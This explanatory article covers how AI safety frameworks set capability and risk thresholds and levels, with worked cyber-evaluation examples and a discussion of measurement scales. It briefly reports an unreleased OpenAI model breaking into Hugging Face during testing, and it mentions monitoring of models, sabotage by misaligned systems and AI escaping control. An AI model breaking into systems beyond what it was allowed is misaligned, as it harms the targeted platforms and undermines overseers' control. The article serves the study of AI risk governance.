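# Setting and spacing thresholds on a graded scale of AI danger

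## Thresholds, risk levels and the safety frameworks that use them

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states in advance which abilities would make a new system too dangerous for its present safeguards, and what it will do if a system has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose systems. The frameworks cover large-scale harms such as cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, biological weapons made by people who could not have made them alone, and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December of that year and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These frameworks were voluntary, but laws in California and the European Union now address the same practices, and OpenAI (2026) published a companion document in May to explain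 how its framework fits these laws.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Suppose a developer fears that criminals will use its system to break into hospital networks. Its staff decide what the system would have to be able to do before such break-ins became markedly more likely, such as attacking well-defended networks unaided. They make that ability a capability threshold, which means the framework requires stronger safeguards once a system reaches it. Testers can't check for the ability by attacking real hospitals, so they build, for example, 100 practice networks and count how many the system breaks into. They give it software tools, repeated tries and carefully worked instructions, because a serious attacker would do the same. This effort to bring out the most a system can do is called elicitation.

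The developer also picks a bar, the test result it will treat as a sign that a system may have reached the capability threshold. With a bar of 50, a system that breaks into at least 50 of the 100 networks triggers the safeguards. These might be filters that block requests for attack code, checks on who may use the system, and stronger protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer has to wait until the safeguards are ready.

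The danger point underlies both the threshold and the bar. It is the true capability at which expected harm, with current safeguards, exceeds what is tolerable, and no test shows it directly. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability of success and by the harm per success, usually counted per year. If 200 gangs a year try to shut down a hospital, 1 in 100 succeeds and each success costs $50 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. An AI system changes that figure largely through uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the system than without it. If the success rate rises to 3 in 100, the expected harm triples, even if no more gangs try.

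Actual decisions are less clear-cut than a count out of 100. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold, because it thought such tests might miss new risks or prove too cautious. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on July 8, still does not specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model is far enough away. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

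OpenAI faced the same difficulty with a model called Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, given test results and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, the top level in its framework. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. The possibility alone had been enough to trigger a safeguard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had applied new monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools since August 7. The company had been less cautious a few weeks earlier, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. The monitoring was not running on that model because,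 according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Developers and governments can tie safeguards to things other than an AI system's abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation. Under the promise, they could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. A month later, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguished between compute, capability and risk thresholds and gave each a different role.

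A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reporting above 10<sup>26</sup>. Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first step to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

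A risk threshold, at the other end, is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever capability produces it. For AI, such a limit might be that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Older industries set numerical limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, operators typically have to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

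In principle, risk thresholds are a better guide than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm itself. Companies mostly rely on capability thresholds because they can test what a model can do, whereas risk also depends on factors outside the laboratory: how many malicious people want to use the model, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues judged that estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable, and noted that a limit on estimated risk gives a company an incentive to produce low estimates.

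Relying on capabilities also has drawbacks. Companies have tended to ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and to neglect how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants. Capability thresholds also have no common unit, whereas risk thresholds can use one, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and weapons. A company may therefore set its cyber threshold at a far higher level of risk than its biological one without noticing. The paper recommends defining risk thresholds first, using them to inform but not dictate where the capability thresholds are set, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

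InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of December 1, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, along with other evaluations. A limit based on perplexity alone would track general ability rather than a particular harm, so it would sit somewhere between a compute threshold and the capability thresholds now in use.

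### The levels in force

A framework with several thresholds of rising severity divides systems into risk levels, ordered classes that call for different safeguards. Numbering such levels comes from biology, where biosafety levels 1 to 4 grade laboratories by the containment their organisms require. Anthropic's 2023 policy adopted this numbering for its AI Safety Levels (ASL). Since October 2024, the ASL numbers have referred to groups of safeguards rather than models. ASL-3, for example, includes access controls, measures against theft of the weights, and classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

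The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be version 2, last updated on April 15, 2025. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied that version, reduced the levels to two, High and Critical. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite because the framework, most of which dates from December 2023 by Constantin's account, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The rewrite seems not to have come out by the end of November, but OpenAI's practice has already changed. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches outside customers.

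Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. These are the capabilities at which a model, without mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, includes levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. The table paraphrases the main levels at the three companies.

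| Company and level | What the system can do | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Amplify existing pathways to severe harm | Puts safeguards in place before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | Puts safeguards in place already during development |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Maintains ASL-3 protections or better |
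| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and deploy a novel weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Extends protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use |
| Anthropic, automated research | Fully replace the company's research staff at competitive cost, or bring about a dramatic acceleration of AI progress | Pursues ambitious security research, logs all critical development work, has outsiders review its risk reports |
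| Google DeepMind, cyber | Give attackers enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Applies mitigations and argues in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable |

OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ in kind as well as degree. In cybersecurity, a High system removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. In OpenAI's plain-language version for Astra, a Critical system with suitable tools and access finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and works out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance. Critical is recognizably worse than High, but the definitions don't quantify the difference in number of systems, working hours or dollars of damage.

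Moving up a level nevertheless places heavy demands on a developer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that a High system needs safeguards before deployment and a Critical one needs them during development. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. By August 2026, Constantin had put the extra computation needed for one part of that response at about 20%. That part is new monitoring that samples every token (a word or piece of a word) a model processes.

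The labels CB-1 and CB-2 (for "chemical and biological") come from Anthropic's other publications, and its policy describes the two thresholds without them. The CB-2 wording changed in May 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a system crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing towards a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. The system must now be able to substitute for a leading specialist, but the weapon only has to be comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change. However, because the new wording requires more skill from the system but a less severe weapon, the wording alone doesn't show whether the threshold as a whole rose or fell. Anthropic's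 *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists the automated-research threshold as updated.

Anthropic's table has one more row, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It covers AI that people rely on heavily and that could raise the odds of a later catastrophe through sabotage. The table has had no row for cyberattacks since version 3.0 (February 2026). Hacking ability like Astra's, which put Astra in OpenAI's highest class, would therefore not make a Claude model cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

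Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. Earlier versions of its policy required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates the measures it expects to take regardless of what other companies do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It does promise to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold. That promise applies for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

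### Where to put the bar, and how far apart to put the levels

The developer with 100 practice networks and a bar of 50 tests two systems, one of which breaks into 49 networks and the other into 50. The rule lets the developer release the first with ordinary safeguards but makes it hold back the second, although a single lucky guess could account for the difference and a criminal gang would find the two about equally useful. The developer therefore has to decide how far below the danger point to set the bar as a safety margin, and what to do about a score that might land on the other side of the bar if the test were repeated.

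Suppose a developer labels systems from 50 upward High and wants to mark off a Critical level above them. It could draw the line at 60, 75 or 95. The two names form an ordinal scale, which gives only order, so they don't help it choose. The two British nuclear limits differ by a factor of 100 in the yearly probability of a death. Nobody has stated such a figure for the distance between High and Critical, and when Anthropic revised its policy in March 2025, it remarked that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A developer that wants levels anyway has to decide how much more dangerous a system must be to belong in the next one, and what unit to measure the difference in.

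## How danger rises with capability near the bar

A system that breaks into 49 of the developer's 100 practice networks misses the bar of 50 by one. How much safer it is than a system that scores 50 depends on how expected harm grows with capability. Let H(c) be the expected yearly harm from a system of capability c under ordinary safeguards, and let b be the bar. If H is continuous, it never jumps, so for any difference in harm, however small, every system close enough to the bar has an expected harm that differs from H(b) by less than that amount. A developer that considers $1 million a year negligible will then find a range just below its bar where systems are only negligibly safer than a system at the bar.

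As long as harm is continuous, a threshold cannot by itself make near-misses much safer than the systems it catches. Lowering the bar doesn't change this. If the developer moves it to 40, the near-misses are systems that score 39, which are about as dangerous as those that score 40.

### Straight, S-shaped and stepped curves

What a bar can achieve depends on the shape of the curve relating danger to capability. The table gives expected harm, in millions of dollars a year, for three invented curves.

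| Networks broken into | Straight | S-shaped | Stepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 8 | 10 |
| 49 | 49 | 44 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| 60 | 60 | 92 | 90 |

On the straight curve, each extra network adds $1 million of harm, so a system that scores 49 does 2% less harm than one at the bar of 50. Lowering the bar to 40 reduces the harm from the most dangerous system below it from $49 million to $39 million. Each further point reduces that harm by another $1 million, so the curve gives the developer no reason to stop at one score rather than another.

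On the S-shaped curve 100/(1 + e<sup>−(c − 50)/4</sup>), harm in millions of dollars barely rises with capability c at first, climbs steeply around 50 and levels off towards $100 million. A system at 49, just below a bar of 50, does only 12% less harm than one at the bar. But lowering the bar to 40 cuts the most harm a system below it can do from $44 million to $6 million.

The continuity argument fails at one point on the stepped curve. Harm jumps from $10 million to $90 million a year at a score of 50, so a bar at 50 separates systems that differ ninefold in harm. But the developer has to find the step. With a bar of 52, systems that score 50 or 51 are released with ordinary safeguards and cause $90 million in harm a year, while a bar of 40 is no safer than one of 50 and holds back more systems. A perfect step is also unlikely, because attackers differ. One gang can use a system that does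 half the work and another needs a system that does all of it, so harm rises in many small steps at different scores, which add up to a slope.

Government testers of frontier models assume that a model's chance of solving a task, which is one factor in expected harm, follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a capability scale on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 9% chance at some task would have a 50% chance after gaining 400 points, 91% after 800 and 99% after 1,200. A 400-point gain therefore adds 41 percentage points in the middle of the curve and 8 near the top.

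Because the safeguards apply only from 50, a system at 49 can be more dangerous than one at 50. If the safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, a system at 50 on the straight curve causes $5 million of harm a year instead of $50 million. A system at 49 is released without them and causes $49 million, almost ten times as much. A developer that wants to avoid the cost of the safeguards therefore has a reason to stop training at 49.

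### Why an attack of many steps gives a steep curve

To take over a company's network, an intruder typically has to find a weak machine, steal passwords from it, use them to reach other machines and finally gain administrator rights. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) model such an attack in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* as a chain of stages that must all succeed. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is the product of each stage's probability of success, given that all earlier stages succeeded.

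Suppose that an attack has 32 steps and that a system completes each with the same probability p, independently of the others. The system then completes the whole attack with probability p<sup>32</sup>, which is about 3% when p is 0.90, 19% when p is 0.95 and 52% when p is 0.98. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.98 therefore makes the full attack about 15 times as likely to succeed. A 1% relative increase in p makes success about 37% more likely, since 1.01<sup>32</sup> is roughly 1.37.

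This curve is steep but has no jump. The probability of full success is 18.7% at a step reliability of 0.949 and 19.4% at 0.95, so a system just under a bar of 0.95 is nearly as dangerous as one that meets it.

Real attackers often have alternatives, which makes the curve less steep. Anterola and colleagues count phishing and exploiting a software flaw as two routes for first entering a network, either of which is enough. If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting the flaw independently works 20% of the time, at least one works 44% of the time.

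Attackers can also try more than once. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either of two Claude models, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them turn a 3% chance of success into a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts therefore shift the steep part of the curve towards weaker systems. With 100 attempts, a step reliability of 0.80 gives an 8% chance of at least one success, and 0.85 gives 42%. Defenders who notice the failures and respond would reduce these figures. Even so, a bar that is well below the steep part of the curve for a single attempt may be in the middle of it when an attacker can make 100.

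### Results on a 32-step network

AISI has built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the path. The model being tested starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

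AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the path, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the path in 6 of 10 attempts. It also reports 3 completions in 10 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas Anterola and colleagues, who draw on OpenAI's documentation, report 2.

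The last column of the table is calculated for 32 independent steps, each with the same probability p of success. If a run ends at the first failed step, the expected number of completed steps is p + p<sup>2</sup> + … + p<sup>32</sup>. An average of 16 completed steps corresponds to a p of about 0.953, so the chance of completing all 32 is 0.953<sup>32</sup>, or a little over 0.2.

| System | Average steps | Full completions | Completion rate implied by equal steps |
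|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |

All four systems finished less often than they would if every step were equally hard. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a system with a true success rate of 22% would fail all ten about once in eleven times. But all four fell short, which suggests that some steps are much harder than others and that many runs get stuck there. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long operation going.

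When one step is much harder than the rest, the danger depends mostly on the skill that step requires. If 31 steps each succeed with probability 0.99 and one succeeds with probability 0.05, the chance of finishing is under 4%, and further progress on the 31 easy steps can't raise it above 5%. Raising the hard step's probability to 0.50 multiplies the chance of finishing by ten. An average over all steps would largely hide that improvement.

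The average number of steps is also a poor guide to completions because systems with the same average can finish at very different rates. For example, a system that always stops after step 16 and a system that fails at once in half its runs and finishes the other half both average 16 steps, but their completion rates are zero and 50%. Anterola and colleagues' figures offer only weak evidence of this in real systems. They show GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaging 22 steps and completing the path in 2 and 6 of 10 attempts, respectively, but the Mythos figures appear to pair the first checkpoint's average with the newer checkpoint's completions. The first checkpoint finished about as often as GPT-5.5.

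ExploitBench provides better evidence. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress towards taking over a program through a known flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32%, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it achieved the final goal, running code of its own choice on the target, in none of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved that goal in an average of 20 tasks.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

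On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, which was tested with a smaller budget, to 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 for Opus 4.6. None of these models completed the whole path. Somebody who looked only at completions would have seen no progress across these three models and then a sudden ability in April 2026.

Researchers have argued over such jumps since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described abilities that small models lack and that appear abruptly above a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialized coding among the examples. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps might be artifacts of the metric. For example, exact match gives a model no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they used measures that give partial credit, the jumps they examined became smooth curves.

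*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in general terms how a benchmark can make steady improvement look sudden. A model's continuous score can rise evenly with its size, but the benchmark counts a success only when the score passes a fixed mark, so the recorded result flips from failure to success. The text recommends checking, before calling an ability sudden, whether the jump still appears with a continuous score, with different prompts, and when easy and hard tasks are analyzed separately.

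Later work has supported both sides. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews an experiment in which using continuous measures made results on five well-known benchmarks over 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the target compute. On the other side, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt shifts during training in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites research by Du and colleagues in which abilities appeared once prediction error fell to a certain level, whatever the metric.

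Chance in training may explain some of the jumps that remain. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes hundreds of small models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the share of successful models grew gradually. The two clusters remained when the researchers scored the models with a continuous measure of error instead of exact match.

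Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers in 80 different ways and trained it further on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some versions then scored near zero and others at or above the 25% that guessing would give. This shows that a developer can't rely on one small model to predict how a larger one will turn out. It doesn't show that reasoning skill itself arrives suddenly, because the split came largely from whether a version had learned to answer in the required format.

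None of this overturns the continuity argument, which concerns harm as a function of a finished system's capability. If capability jumps from one model to the next, the developer has no system in between to worry about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on a better-protected network called Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts. Any bar set between a 1% and a 99% success rate on this test would have sorted the three models the same way.

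The jump may be smaller outside the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders and that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which may have shortened the attack chain. Intermediate systems also exist during development, even if the developer never releases them. For example, the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, with 3 and 6 completions, were versions of one model.

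Harm often depends on whether the whole task succeeds. An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps may have stolen data along the way but doesn't control the network. A jump in full completions can therefore mean a real jump in danger even when the underlying skill has grown evenly. A continuous measure, such as the average number of steps completed, is still useful because it rises earlier, as it did before the first full completion.

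Harm can also keep rising after a test score has reached its maximum. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time they finished a run, but the median cost per success fell from $429 with the older model to $168 with the newer one. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

### Heaps and speed limits

Philosophers call the underlying puzzle the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one more grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so no amount of sand should be a heap. In the AI version, a system that can't break into any network is safe. Being able to break into one more network never seems to make a safe system dangerous, so a system that can break into all 100 should be safe too.

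When the harm is measurable, it is easy to see that the mistake is treating a negligible difference as no difference. On the straight curve, 100 differences of $1 million add up to $100 million. A developer makes this mistake if it raises its bar by a point whenever a useful system narrowly reaches it. Koessler and colleagues list protection against such motivated reasoning as one advantage of deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable.

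Legislators often set sharp limits on continuous scales. A car at 71 miles an hour on a British motorway is hardly more dangerous than one at 69, but only the faster driver breaks the limit. With a fixed limit, drivers know beforehand what they may do, and courts don't have to decide how dangerous each journey was. Anterola and colleagues argue similarly for a yes-or-no trigger, because a company would find it harder to dispute than a chosen percentage.

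Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that a threshold for AI should mark the transition from tolerable to intolerable risk, and that it should be quantitative so that people can tell when they are approaching it. If harm rises smoothly with capability, nothing in the harm itself marks this transition. Somebody has to decide how much harm is tolerable, and that decision determines where the threshold goes.

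### What a well-placed bar can do

If the curve has a steep stretch, the developer can put the bar where that stretch begins. Systems just below the bar will still resemble those at it, but both will cause little harm, as at scores of 39 and 40 on the S-shaped curve. The lowest trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyberattacks follows this idea. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of full completions on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 reached that point. They fix the budget at 100 million tokens because success increases with the number of tokens used and shows no sign of levelling off, so a model with no completions at that budget might succeed with a larger one.

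The point where success on one network starts to climb isn't necessarily the point where harm does. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, but on Zero Energy the same transition would have come several models later. The organizations that criminals attack range from almost undefended to very well defended, so total harm is a sum of many curves that begin to climb at different points. If equal numbers of targets require 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, raising step reliability from 0.90 to 0.98 raises the average chance of success from 16% to 59%. That is less than a fourfold increase, compared with fifteenfold for the 32-step targets alone. The start of the climb is therefore much less distinct for total harm, and at 0.90 the attacker already gets into the easiest targets 43% of the time.

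One reply, which works for any continuous curve, is that systems below the bar need only be safe enough, not much safer than systems at it. If the company or regulator tolerates $50 million of harm a year, and the bar lies at or below the capability that produces that much harm, a system just below the bar is tolerable even though it is almost as dangerous as one at the bar. Koessler and colleagues have the same aim when they use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

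This reply means that danger need not jump at the bar, but the safeguards still change suddenly there. The British nuclear rules make that change more gradual by having a band between their two limits. An AI developer could likewise add monitoring at 40, stricter access checks at 45 and the full set of safeguards at 50. A system that scores 49 would then have most of the safeguards required at 50, and the developer would gain less by stopping just short of the bar.

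Whether a model is "safe enough" also depends on having the bar in the right place, and mistakes in placing it matter more when danger rises steeply with capability. For an attack of 32 equal steps, setting the bar at a step reliability of 0.95 instead of 0.93 roughly doubles the chance of full success that the developer allows, from 10% to 19%. This is one reason to leave a safety margin below the danger point.

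## What a distance means on each measure of capability

A safety margin and the gap between High and Critical are both distances. A developer can choose them sensibly only on a scale where distances have a fixed meaning, and on many scales they don't. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by this property in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), and researchers still use his terms.

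### Order, distance and ratio

An ordinal scale shows only the order of the items on it. Geologists use the Mohs scale to rank minerals by which can scratch which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. In laboratory measurements, corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum, although both gaps are one step on the scale. A geologist could renumber the three minerals 8, 20 and 21 and lose no information.

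On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. A rise of 20 °C is twice a rise of 10 °C, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. But 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. Length and money are measured on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so "twice as much" holds in every unit.

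The claim that the step from High to Critical is twice as big as the step up to High requires at least an interval scale. The claim that Critical is twice as dangerous as High requires a ratio scale, such as expected harm in dollars a year. The names of the levels give only their order. Numbering ordinary, High and Critical systems 0, 1 and 3 makes the upper gap twice as large as the lower one. Numbering them 0, 5 and 6 keeps the same order but makes the upper gap a fifth of the lower one.

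Test scores can mislead in the same way as names, though they seem more reliable. Suppose systems A, B and C break into 50, 75 and 90 of the developer's 100 practice networks. The table shows these results in four ways. The odds are successes divided by failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Measure | A | B | C | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
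| Networks broken into | 50 | 75 | 90 | 25 | 15 |
| Odds of success | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Log-odds of success | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Average attempts per success | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

All four measures rank the systems in the same order, but which gap is larger depends on the measure. By the count of networks, B is further from A than from C. By the odds, C is three times as far from B as B is from A, and by the log-odds the two gaps are equal. All of these comparisons are correct. If criminals make a fixed number of attempts a year and each success does the same damage, expected harm rises with the number of networks. A gang that pays for every attempt and keeps trying until one works will care more about the bottom row.

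An Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that on any AI benchmark "one small step in score could mean a giant leap for capability", or the reverse. A higher score is still evidence of a better model. But judging whether progress is speeding up requires a scale that is linear in capability, and benchmark scores may depart from linearity by an unknown amount.

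A measure can also be a ratio scale of one quantity and only an ordinal scale of another. A boxer's weight in kilograms is a ratio scale of mass, but a boxer of 100 kilograms doesn't hit twice as hard as one of 50. Training operations, working hours and prediction error likewise have true zeros, so a developer can say exactly how far apart two systems are in any of them, but that doesn't establish how far apart they are in danger. Stevens conceded that researchers often get useful results by treating ordinal numbers as if they had real distances, so a developer needn't abandon such measures, but it does need to find out where equal steps on the measure stop being equal steps in danger.

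### Training compute

A developer can count the operations in a training run, and 10<sup>26</sup> operations are exactly ten times 10<sup>25</sup>. A common rule of thumb estimates the count as six times the number of training tokens times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) used on each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on any one token. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* describes a Microsoft mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. By the rule of thumb, a model with 80 billion active parameters reaches the EU's limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 21 trillion tokens, compared with 0.6 trillion for a model that uses all 2.8 trillion parameters on every token.

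Researchers usually count compute in factors of ten because each tenfold increase reduces prediction error by a roughly constant share. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that error fell in proportion to C<sup>−0.05</sup>, where C is the compute used in training. Each tenfold increase therefore multiplies the error by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Under this law, going from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations reduces the error by the same share as going from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>, the limit in the revoked US order, although the second step takes ten times as many extra operations.

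The equality holds only while training methods stay the same. Microsoft claims that pretraining its MAI Base 2 was 4 to 12 times as efficient, per operation, as pretraining the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro Base. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the claim is right, 10<sup>25</sup> operations with Microsoft's methods achieve what would have taken between 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> with DeepSeek's. At the top of that range, a model that just reaches the EU limit of 10<sup>25</sup> would match one beyond the old US limit of 10<sup>26</sup>.

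As methods improve, models under a fixed compute limit become more capable. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its limit to account for better algorithms or hardware. The Act also counts only the computation used to train a model. It leaves out the extra tokens used when an attacker lets the finished model work longer on a task, even though these can raise the chance of success.

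### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No single benchmark could cover the whole range of models, because old models fail everything on a hard one and new models solve everything on an easy one. Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different papers. They use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

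Epoch applies the idea to whole benchmarks. The expected score P of model m on benchmark b, as a share of the maximum, is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)</sup>)

where C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty and α<sub>b</sub> is a slope that fixes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still get comparable values if other models link them, as when a model from 2024 took both an old test and a new one. The formula leaves the zero and the size of a point open. Epoch settled both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.

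Rearranging the formula shows what a point stands for:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)

The left side is the log-odds of success. Equal steps in the ECI add equal amounts to it on any one benchmark, so ten points add 10α<sub>b</sub> whether the model starts at 120 or 150. The same step changes the odds more on benchmarks with steeper slopes. Ten points multiply the odds by e, about 2.7, when the slope is 0.1, and by 7.4 when it is 0.2.

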